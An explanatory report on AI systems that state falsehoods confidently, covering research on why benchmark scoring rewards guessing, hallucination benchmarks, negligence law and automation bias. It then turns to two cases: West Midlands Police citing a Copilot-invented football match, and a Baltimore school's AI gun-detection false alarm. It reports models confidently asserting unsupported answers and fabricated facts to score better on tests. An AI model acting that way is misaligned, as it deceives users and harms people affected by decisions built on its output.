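# AI systems that state falsehoods confidently: responsibility, duty of care and regulation in security and other high-stakes uses

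## Why AI systems state falsehoods confidently, and what a duty of care requires

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as truths. The best-known cases come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants. A user who asks one for a court ruling on a narrow point may get an invented case name, date and quotation. Detection systems make a related error when they raise an alert about something that is not there. Police forces, armed services, hospitals, lawyers and computer security teams now act on both kinds of output, and the harm from a false one often falls on people who had no say in the decision.

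Much of the legal argument is about how much checking the builders and users of these systems must do. Lawyers usually frame this as a *duty of care*, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to others. Which steps are reasonable depends partly on the technology, since a precaution that works against rare, obvious faults may be useless against common ones that look like correct answers.

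A *confident falsehood* is a false output that comes with no sign of doubt. It can be invented text or a *false alarm*, which is an alert from a detection system when there is nothing to detect. *Hallucination* is a narrower term for invented or unsupported content that a generative model presents as fact. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, prefers the word "confabulation". The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines this as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The definition also covers outputs that depart from the user's own material or contradict what the system generated earlier in the same exchange, so a summary that misreports its source document counts. NIST adds that systems can invent citations and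 reasoning steps to support a false answer, which makes it harder to check an answer by reading the reasons given for it.

*Calibration* is the match between how sure a system appears and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A system can be accurate but badly calibrated. If it is right 95 times in 100 but states the other five answers with equal assurance, it may be harder to use safely than a less accurate system that flags its doubtful answers, because the reader can't tell which five to check. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated answers it was unsure about.

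### Why guessing pays

An influential explanation is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. It traces the problem to two stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns to reproduce statistical patterns in large amounts of text. Some facts follow patterns, such as the spelling of common words. Others are arbitrary, such as a person's birthday, which can't be predicted from their name. If the birthday appears in the text once or never, the model has little to go on. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

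Their proof turns this intuition into a lower bound. Any model that generates statements can also serve as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold and invalid otherwise. Where true and false statements look alike, as with birthdays, the classifier will make many mistakes, and the generator must then make mistakes too. In simplified form:

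error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The middle term is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as there are with dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the result means that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors.

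Developers then adjust the model in post-training, partly to reduce such errors. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to judge their models encourage these errors. Most of the tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365. A model that always guesses will therefore outrank one that knows just as much but admits when it doesn't know an answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

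They propose a penalty for wrong answers, with the terms stated in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and a wrong answer would then cost t/(1 − t) points. Suppose the model's chance of being right is p. Its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. Take t = 0.9, for which the penalty is 9 points. A model with 70% confidence can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0 if it answers and 0 if it declines, so it should decline. At 95% confidence the sum is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, and answering pays. Under the usual grading, the model at 70% would expect 0.7 points for the very same answer.

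A penalty of nine points for an error implies that a false answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect real-world harm, but they think this is impractical for a general test because the harm varies with the application and the user. A hospital or a police force is better placed to set the penalty because it knows how it will use the answer and roughly how much harm a mistake would do.

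The argument proves that guessing is the best strategy under a certain kind of test. It is less certain how widely this applies, because the proof is weaker evidence than an experiment in which a developer changed the grading and hallucinations fell. It does show, contrary to two common beliefs, that search tools don't cure the problem and that hallucination is avoidable. Search tools reduce hallucination, but when a search finds nothing useful, the same scoring still rewards a guess. A system that looked up answers in a fixed database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would leave most questions unanswered. A developer who releases a system that guesses has therefore chosen to accept some errors so that it can answer more questions. That choice will matter if a court asks what the developer could have done differently.

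### What current hallucination rates measure

Published hallucination rates from 2026 run from about 2% to 94%, and much of the spread comes from what each test counts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from a firm that benchmarks AI models, tests factual recall in fields that include law, health, business and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model did not get right, and is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, the model gave about 12 wrong answers per hundred. Those 12 are among the 21 questions it did not get right, so its hallucination rate would be above half. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have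 the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A model that can answer few questions can still get a low rate by declining most of the others.

A new AI model can know more than its predecessor and yet be less likely to hold back when it doesn't know the answer. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported what was then a record accuracy of 67.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, up from 65.4% for the model before it. The hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, because the new model attempted more of the questions, and the two effects cancelled out in the overall score. The question set has since changed, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for Fable 5.2. Anthropic found a similar pattern in another of its models, Claude Mythos 5.1, which declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. That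 trade-off is fair for a quiz, but someone drafting a witness statement might well prefer fewer wrong answers, even if that meant fewer right ones.

Software is a clearer case because an invented name is easy to check against a public register. Programmers rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name, and language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models, with roughly 40,000 responses each, and reports that the share of package names that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. When the researchers instead counted the share of responses that contained an invented package, GPT-5.4-mini went from worst to best, at 2.15%. It had refused nearly a third of the prompts, and a refusal contains no invented package. Both counts are valid, and a programmer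 who needs an answer could reasonably use a different one from a security officer who worries about bad code.

Fabrication rates depend even more on the request than on the unit of counting. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 coding requests that were impossible to fulfil, some of which involved packages that do not exist. For npm, the main register of JavaScript packages, the models treated the invented material as real on 94% of prompts. For invented features of the Java language the figure was 33%, and among the largest models 15%. Every model fabricated an answer to eleven of the prompts, and no model did so on ten others. The npm figure comes from only twelve prompts, written to provoke the error, so it is weak evidence about everyday programming. But a user who starts from a false premise, such as an investigator asking about an incident that never happened, is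 in a situation closer to this test than to the one with rates under 6%.

An error rate from a published test does not carry over to another use, because the rate depends on the subject, whether the system may search or decline to answer, how the user words the request and what is counted in the denominator. An organisation that wants to know how often its own system errs has to check a sample of that system's outputs.

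### Negligence, strict liability and the price of a check

Three parties matter when a false output does harm. The *developer* builds the AI system and puts it on the market. The *deployer* is the organisation or professional that uses it in its own work. The *affected person* is harmed by an output without choosing to use the system, such as a patient whose notes contain an invented symptom. One company can be both developer and deployer. The affected person often learns only afterwards that an AI system was involved.

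*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by breaking a duty of care. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a claimant has to prove four things:

- Duty: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care.
- Breach: the defendant did less than a reasonable person in that position would have done.
- Causation: the breach led to the harm, so that reasonable care would probably have prevented it.
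- Damage: the claimant suffered a kind of loss that the law compensates.

A false output does not by itself prove any of these. A deployer may have checked the output with reasonable care and still missed the error. A deployer that checked nothing may also escape liability if a reasonable check would have missed the error too.

Under *strict liability*, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant must prove the defect and its link to the harm, but not fault. Supporters say this gives developers a reason to prevent errors by making them bear the full cost. The lawyer Nanda Min Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, prefers negligence. Htin argues that strict liability would burden innovation, and that it suits fixed products better than systems that keep changing after release, for which a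 continuing duty to monitor makes more sense. But Htin would also have courts presume that a developer was negligent after an unexplained harm unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard, which brings the two regimes closer together. European Union law combines accuracy duties with strict liability.

Breach is usually the hard element. One well-known way to decide it comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is a breach if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

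B < P × L

English courts weigh much the same factors without writing them as a formula.

Suppose a surveying firm uses a language model to draft reports for house buyers. Checking each draft against the surveyor's own notes would take 20 pounds of staff time. If 1% of drafts contain a material falsehood, such as a statement that a roof is sound when nobody inspected it, and each one costs the buyer 50,000 pounds, the expected loss is 0.01 × 50,000 = 500 pounds per report. That is 25 times the cost of the check, so a firm that skips it is in breach. Strictly, the cost should be compared with the expected loss that the check prevents. If the check catches only four falsehoods in five, it prevents an expected loss of 400 pounds per report, and the firm is still in breach for skipping it.

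Deployers seldom know P and cannot get it from the published rates. Sometimes they can decide without it. In the example, the check is worth its cost as long as more than one draft in 2,500 contains a material falsehood, and a firm that has never measured its error rate has no grounds for claiming a lower one. But if the only adequate check were a second visit to the house at 400 pounds, the break-even point would be one draft in 125, and the case would depend on an error rate that nobody knows. Htin points out that courts are then prone to infer from the harm itself that somebody left out a precaution. He proposes a central register to which deployers would have to report serious failures and near misses, which would give courts and insurers an estimate of P over time.

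B, the burden of precaution, can be just as hard to estimate. If a hospital buys a tool because it finds tumours that no doctor can see, a doctor cannot verify its findings by looking at the scan. Htin says the burden of checking then approaches infinity. The formula would excuse the hospital from checking only if looking at the scan were the sole precaution available. But the hospital could test the tool on old scans where the outcome is known, order a biopsy before surgery, or not use the tool for that purpose, and each of these has a finite burden.

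The formula fits worst where the loss is not money. A false statement in a police report can put someone in a cell. Courts award sums for wrongful detention, but these compensate a person afterwards and do not set how much risk of detention the police may impose on people to save time. If a night in custody is priced low enough, a force that saves ten minutes on each of thousands of reports counts as careful. The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Here the deployer keeps the saving, while the affected person, who agreed to nothing, bears the risk. Htin acknowledges that some scholars reject the economic test in favour of corrective justice, the view that liability exists to put right a wrong between one particular person and another. Moral responsibility is a separate question, since a party can owe compensation even if nobody meant to deceive.

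### Why a human reviewer may miss the error

Most organisations that use AI in serious decisions respond to these worries by having a person review the output first. That amounts to *human oversight* only if the person has the knowledge, time and authority to reject an output before it takes effect. Even then, *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes the review less reliable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two forms of this bias: people follow wrong advice, and they overlook problems that the machine failed to flag.

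*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with medical experts, gives an idea of the size of the first effect. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate, sometimes under time pressure. The researchers checked whether each estimate was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, an expert's second estimate crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments, and the share must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong. Time pressure left the frequency of these errors about the same but made them larger. After filtering, the sample was too small for the planned statistical tests, so these figures are simple counts.

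Other experiments found effects ranging from mild to severe. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 40 mammograms, 12 of which carried a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI system. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct grades fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. It fell less among very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%. At the mild end, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that 9.0% of a sample of the American public followed wrong advice from an AI system, compared with 3.9% of cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The study did not test whether they would miss problems that the system had failed to flag.

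Effort seems to explain part of the difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Both conditions are common in offices that have just bought a system to save time. NIST also notes that people may come to over-rely on generative AI as it becomes more reliable, so fewer people may look for the errors that remain.

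Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that reviewers over-rely on AI less when they have to reach their own view before seeing its output. This does not always prevent over-reliance, because the experts in the tumour-cell experiment had already made their own estimates when the AI's output changed their minds. Htin would go further and treat a deployer as negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the work around human limits, which includes training people on how the system fails. Otherwise the reviewer becomes what he calls a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for an error they had little chance of catching. These experiments suggest that a signature from a reviewer who has seen only the AI's output is weak proof of reasonable care. *Verification*, which means checking the output against a source independent of the AI system, gives the reviewer a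 basis for disagreeing with it.

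## The West Midlands Police report that cited a football match that never happened

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham, with no Maccabi supporters in the ground. Three weeks earlier, a Birmingham City Council safety committee had followed a recommendation from West Midlands Police and advised Villa not to give them tickets. Such bans are very unusual in England, and the prime minister called this one the wrong decision. The force later defended the ban in a written report that contained several false statements, including a reference to an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United that never took place. A member of police staff had got the reference from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

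The police were the deployer and Microsoft was the developer. The supporters were affected persons, and they had no way of knowing that an AI system had contributed to the case against them.

### From a Copilot search to a ban

The invented match entered police planning almost six weeks before the ban. On 5 September 2025, the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in the United Kingdom, according to Guildford (2026), a letter to Parliament from Craig Guildford, then the force's chief constable. The result was emailed to the "silver" commander within hours. When British police plan large events, a gold commander sets the strategy and a silver commander turns it into a plan. The match went into the silver plan, and the intelligence manager presented it at the first gold meeting on 17 September.

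A past football fixture is an arbitrary fact, much like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues used to explain why language models guess. The wrong answer also looked researched, because by the time it reached the police report it included a competition (the Europa Conference League), a stage and a date (9 November 2023).

In September the force still expected to host the Maccabi supporters. That changed after a chief inspector held a video call on 1 October with Dutch police commanders about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, reviewed the operation and described the Dutch information as the tipping point. He was giving evidence to the cross-party committee of MPs that oversees the interior ministry (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

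On 7 October the silver commander briefed the council's safety advisory group (SAG). By then the police preferred to have no away supporters at the match. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the recording and found no material inaccuracy in the briefing, according to his letter to the home secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). On 9 October the SAG's chair asked the force for a clearer rationale. The gold commander replied the next day with a letter that contained several inaccurate statements about Amsterdam.

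The SAG heard from the police again on 16 October and advised Villa to cut Maccabi's allocation to zero. After strong public criticism, it met on 24 October to reconsider. For that meeting, the silver commander wrote the report that cited the West Ham match. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report.

| What the police report stated | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
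| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers over several days | Dutch commanders put the number at 1,200; the force's own records of their briefing put it at about 2,000 |
| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 Maccabi fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
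| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag; official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter landed in a canal, apparently thrown there by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
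| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

### Whether Copilot caused the ban

The headline of *West Midlands police admit AI error*, a trade-press article in Computing, put the AI error "behind" the decision to ban the fans. This is a common account, and the usual objection is that the SAG gave its advice on 16 October, eight days before it received the report with the invented match.

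That objection is too quick, because the supposed West Ham match had been in police planning since early September. Cooke accepts that the report's inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they settled on their recommendation. But they had known of the match for almost four weeks while still planning to host the supporters, which suggests that it carried little weight. The sentence that Cooke quotes from the report also gives only an opponent, a competition and a date, and mentions no trouble.

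The claims about Amsterdam are more serious, because it was Amsterdam that changed the force's mind. The MPs on the Home Affairs Committee disclosed in their inquiry report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), that they had seen confidential evidence indicating that some of the force's key claims about the disorder there also came from a Copilot query. Some of this material was in the gold commander's letter of 10 October, so it reached the SAG's chair six days before the advice. The doubtful statements in that letter included claims that people had been thrown into the river and that the disorder was organised and aimed at Muslim communities. The committee does not identify which of them came from Copilot.

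Even so, the letter cannot have created the police preference, because the SAG's chair was writing to ask for the reasons behind it. On 8 October, two days before the letter, the national football policing unit had already told the Home Office that the SAG's working assumption was a match without away fans. The police briefing on 16 October did not repeat the letter's errors. The letter may, however, have helped the recommendation survive a request for better reasons.

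Neither Cooke nor the committee says when somebody asked Copilot about Amsterdam. An answer obtained before 7 October could have shaped the recommendation itself, whereas a question asked after the chair's request on 9 October looks more like a search for supporting material. Dame Karen Bradley, who chairs the committee, put a similar suspicion to Guildford in January, and he denied it. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara, who took over as gold commander on 17 October, replied that the search that produced the West Ham match dated from when the force still planned to receive the fans. The date Guildford later supplied supports O'Hara's account of that search, but it doesn't establish when the Amsterdam question was asked.

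Several of the errors have human explanations. Guildford told MPs that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption" about how many the Dutch would have needed over several days. Dutch commanders remember mentioning 5,000 officers to the force, but about an Israeli national team match in Paris. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, had influenced the force's assessment of Maccabi's supporters. The committee agreed, and also pointed to the force's bad experience with Legia Warsaw fans in 2023 and to local tension over the war in Gaza. It could not rule out political pressure. Neither inquiry found evidence that antisemitism had motivated the decision.

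Copilot probably gave false support to a recommendation that the police would have made anyway. If so, it was a contributing error, and a fairly small one in the case of the West Ham match. But the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious allegations against police in England and Wales, wrote in an update on its investigation that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the decision to ban the fans (IOPC, 2026). This fits Cooke's dates only if the IOPC means the decision to keep the ban.

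### The checks that failed

Checking the West Ham match would have taken somebody a few minutes, which is the burden of the precaution in Learned Hand's formula. In her statement to the Commons, Bradley asked why nobody had phoned the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, about its experience of the match (Hansard, *Home Affairs Committee*, 2026). A published fixture list would also have been enough.

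The force had a hint that something was wrong. Guildford told MPs that an officer had looked for Maccabi's earlier visits in the national football intelligence system and found nothing. This did not prove that there had been no match, since Roberts explained that forces file match reports there when there is an incident of note. Maccabi had played in England before without leaving a record in the system. But the force had good reason to consult a third source when the official system showed nothing and Copilot gave a full set of details.

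The force could have checked its draft account of Amsterdam against a better source it already had. According to Cooke, the official Dutch reports that the force had assessed during its planning confirmed that the person in the canal was a Maccabi supporter.

O'Hara told the committee that, under police intelligence procedure, staff assess incoming information, try to corroborate it from other sources and give it a code that governs how others may handle it. Cooke found that some of the material in the report of 24 October had not passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing it. As a result, the force did not properly validate everything it relied on.

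The failure to send the finished report through the intelligence structure explains less about the false West Ham match than it first seems to. The intelligence manager ran the Copilot search and briefed the result to the gold meeting, so the error started among the people whose job was to test such information. Reviewing the report would have given them a second chance to catch it, but staff who had accepted the match in September might have accepted it again in October.

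The chief inspector took handwritten notes during the call with the Dutch police, typed them into an email on 9 October and destroyed the originals. Nobody recorded the call. The Dutch police dispute much of the force's account. They agree that they said they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, but they told the committee that this was because of disorder by local people as well as Maccabi fans. Without the notes, it is very hard to separate what the Dutch commanders said from what the chief inspector misunderstood and what Copilot supplied.

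People outside the force also missed the errors. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the SAG for accepting the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards, even though the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner who oversaw the force, told MPs in December that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, yet in the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate report that contradicted it. Automation bias cannot explain Foster's lapse, because nobody had yet told him that AI was involved.

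### The denials to Parliament

Guildford twice gave the committee a wrong account of where the match came from. On 1 December 2025 he attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he said, "We do not use AI", and added that an officer had found the match on Google. O'Hara told the same hearing that the force had not used AI.

Guildford said he learned three days later that this was wrong, and he wrote to the committee on 12 January to correct the record. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, quoted his "profound apology" and his statement that he had honestly believed what he told MPs. The force's football officer had also done a Google search, which may be why the wrong explanation was believed. Meanwhile, another interviewee had told Cooke the truth, calling the match "an AI hallucination".

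The committee accepted that Guildford had not intended to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing, although others in the force knew by then. MPs had asked him directly about AI five weeks before that hearing, and the committee said his failure to establish the facts showed "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". When an AI output has passed through an email, a plan and a briefing, nothing in it shows that it came from AI, so a chief officer who wants to know whether staff used AI has to ask the person who did the research.

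The search was also unauthorised. Bradley told the Commons that the force was considering using AI at the time but had not yet approved it, and the committee saw evidence that staff did not at first tell Guildford or O'Hara that Copilot had been used. O'Hara pointed out that professional guidance for public order policing recommends open-source research (research in publicly available material), so looking things up online was not in itself the problem.

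The inquiries established almost nothing about Microsoft's role. No one from the company is on the committee's list of witnesses, and none of the roughly 200 documents that Cooke's team had collected by January came from it. Neither Cooke's letter nor the committee's report reproduces the intelligence manager's question or Copilot's answer, so it is unclear whether Copilot linked to any web pages, whether those pages mentioned the match, or whether the screen displayed a warning about mistakes. A court would need these details to judge the developer's share of responsibility.

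### Who has answered for the errors

Chief Constable Guildford was the first person to lose his post. On 14 January 2026, the day Cooke's letter appeared, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons that she had lost confidence in him. She could not dismiss him because, as Westminster Brief records, Parliament took that power from home secretaries in 2011 and left it with police and crime commissioners, and Mahmood said she intended to restore it. Guildford announced his retirement two days later, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI under the radar*.

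Cooke's inspectorate could expose the errors but could not punish anyone or order changes. Cooke stressed that he was examining the force's efficiency and effectiveness, not investigating the conduct of individual officers. The inspectorate, HMICFRS, writes that "Recommendations are not orders". Commissioners must publish comments on each of its reports within 56 days, and they and the chief constables are responsible for acting on them. The government has since published a policing White Paper, a statement of planned legislation, that promises the chief inspector a power of direction.

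Parliament's committee could summon witnesses and publish its findings. About two months after the match, its questions and Cooke's inspection revealed that the police had used Copilot. Birmingham City Council, in its *Statement regarding Home Affairs Committee report* (2026), welcomed the committee's conclusion that the police were the "key drivers" of the ban and accepted that the council also had work to do. The government replied to the committee in April 2026. Beyond the Vote's summary of the reply, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), lists commitments to explore stronger guidance for SAGs and possible criteria for designating matches as nationally significant.

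Individual discipline is the IOPC's business, and its investigation was still open in August 2026. By then investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and had notified five people that their conduct was under investigation. For three of them the possible finding is gross misconduct, the most serious category:

- Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report of 24 October.
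- A senior officer who played a lead role in compiling the report allegedly failed to ensure its accuracy.
- A staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

Two other senior officers face the lesser allegation of misconduct, concerning how they oversaw the operation or the report and a lack of balance towards Maccabi's supporters. The IOPC emphasises that a notice does not mean disciplinary proceedings will follow.

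The allegations cover people from the intelligence manager who ran the search to the person who led the force. In the IOPC's summary, they concern a failure to check more than the choice of tool. This seems the right emphasis, because a false figure that an officer misheard on a call would have needed the same checking as one from Copilot. There is some risk, though, that the intelligence manager becomes what Htin calls a liability sponge. The search result went through a commander's plan, a gold meeting and a written report, and at each stage a more senior person could have asked for a source.

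### Rules for AI in police intelligence work

West Midlands Police suspended Copilot in response to the affair. Scott Green, the acting chief constable, told a scrutiny meeting in January that the suspension would last "until further notice" and that he would introduce special training, according to The JC. Police Oracle (2026), a trade publication, reported that the suspension was still in force in March.

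Other British forces were writing rules for Copilot too. Avon and Somerset Police has an acceptable use policy for Copilot Chat dated January 2026. A policy that Surrey Police shares with Sussex covers data and security for tools such as Copilot, and refers staff to national principles from the National Police Chiefs' Council for the rest. The EU's AI Act classes several law-enforcement uses as high-risk, but it does not bind British police. In England and Wales, chief officers have led most of the work on AI with their own budgets, according to the government factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), and they answer for it to their local commissioners. Whether an analyst may use Copilot can therefore depend on their force.

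The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) lists three recommendations that bear on AI. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, should update its guidance on intelligence management to cover AI. Chief constables should apply robust quality checks to any intelligence product or risk assessment that staff prepare with AI. The UK Resilience Academy should issue new guidance for SAGs by the end of 2026, under which members and event organisers would declare any use of AI tools and treat all AI-generated material as needing human verification.

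A declaration of AI use would have helped the SAG in October 2025, since its chair was already asking for better reasons. But a declaration depends on the person who used the tool admitting it. Staff in this case used a tool that the force had not approved, and the chief constable did not find out for four months. Requiring verification is more dependable, provided that claims are checked against a source other than the AI system. If the rule applied only to AI-generated material, it would still have let through the estimate of 5,000 officers. Requiring a named source for every factual claim in a risk assessment would have caught both the estimate and the invented match.

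The government's April reply to the committee predates these recommendations, so it does not answer them. The College of Policing had already begun to act. Its *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) announced in August that PoliceAI, which the College hosts, would open a "Copilot Centre of Excellence" in the autumn to help forces adopt Copilot and share lessons. National policy is therefore to train officers to use Copilot, which West Midlands Police had suspended.

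### What remedy the supporters had

The supporters had few ways to challenge the ban in time. The match was only three weeks after the SAG's advice. The police said in a press release on 16 October that the decision was based on "current intelligence and previous incidents", and the supporters could not have known that some of this came from an AI system.

Guildford told MPs in January that a judicial review process was under way but did not say who had started it. In a judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully, and the usual remedy is an order cancelling the decision. Such an order might have reopened the away section before 6 November, but after that date it could at most establish that the ban had been unlawful.

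A negligence claim would be harder still. Breach might be easy to prove, since the force skipped a check that would have taken minutes. But a supporter would first have to show that the police owed people in their position a duty of care, and then that accurate information would probably have led to a different decision. The evidence suggests it would not have, because the police already preferred a ban before they sent the SAG their inaccurate letter. Maccabi also eventually chose not to take up any tickets, so the claimant would have to explain how they would have got into the ground. The loss might be a wasted flight and a missed match, which English negligence law compensates only in limited circumstances.

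None of the committee's recommendations covers redress for the supporters. Guildford apologised to the MPs, and Green met members of the Jewish community in the West Midlands to apologise for the damage to relations with them. If the IOPC's investigation leads to disciplinary hearings, they could end police careers, but they would not compensate anyone who missed the match.

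## Weapon detection in schools: false alarms and unproven accuracy claims

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, three officials checked an AI system's output and rejected it within two minutes, but armed police still came and handcuffed a student. By contrast, nobody had checked the football match that West Midlands Police cited.

The student was Taki Allen, aged 16. On the evening of 20 October 2025, he was outside the school with friends after football practice, eating Doritos. Omnilert, which scans security camera footage for guns, flagged what he was holding as a possible firearm. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only the crisp packet.

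### How a cancelled alert brought armed police

Baltimore County's schools have used Omnilert since 2023. The software, from a Virginia company of the same name, scans images from more than 7,000 cameras. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), alerts above a set threshold go first to Omnilert's own monitoring staff, who decide whether to pass them on. The district's safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and they are supposed to call the police only if they validate it.

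Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times:

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert sent the district the alert, which its own reviewers had approved.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two of the district's safety managers and a school-safety facilitator from the county police looked at the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so that officer called the local precinct.
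- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived.

The principal did not know the alert had been cancelled. Maryland's inspector general for education, who investigated after receiving complaints, found that she had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Doing this on a phone could hide the text message that cancelled the alert. The Baltimore Banner reported that she told investigators she had tried to contact safety staff and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

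The district's rules were unclear even to its own staff. Principals receive alerts for awareness only and are expected to take any concern to the central security office. But the district's spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol by going to the resource officer, then corrected this later in the week. The district told the inspector general that it had trained principals before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records to prove it.

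The officers were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which did not mention that the alert came from software or that three people had already rejected it. The police department said its officers acted proportionately on the information they had. That may be true, but the department's own facilitator had helped cancel the alert 17 minutes before they arrived. The inspector general warned that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

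Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that his district had had no false positives. Charles County has far fewer students, so luck may explain part of that record. Still, its procedure would have prevented this mistake, because the principal would not have received the alert.

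### Who the students blame

Omnilert and the district both said at first that the system had worked as intended. That was true in a narrow sense, since the design assumes that software will raise false alarms and people will catch them, but Omnilert's own reviewers had approved the image. The company blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen held it, and said most people would still see a gun. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it "looked like a bag of chips". Omnilert has declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy. The inspector general thought the position and movement of Allen's hand had done more than the packet to set off the alert.

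The inspector general found no racial bias, on the grounds that the software analyzes objects and movement, not race. Allen, who is Black, and his family had reason to want stronger evidence, because a system that never receives a person's race as an input can still raise more false alarms about one group than another, for example if it handles dark skin badly in poor light. Only a comparison of false-alarm rates between groups would settle the question.

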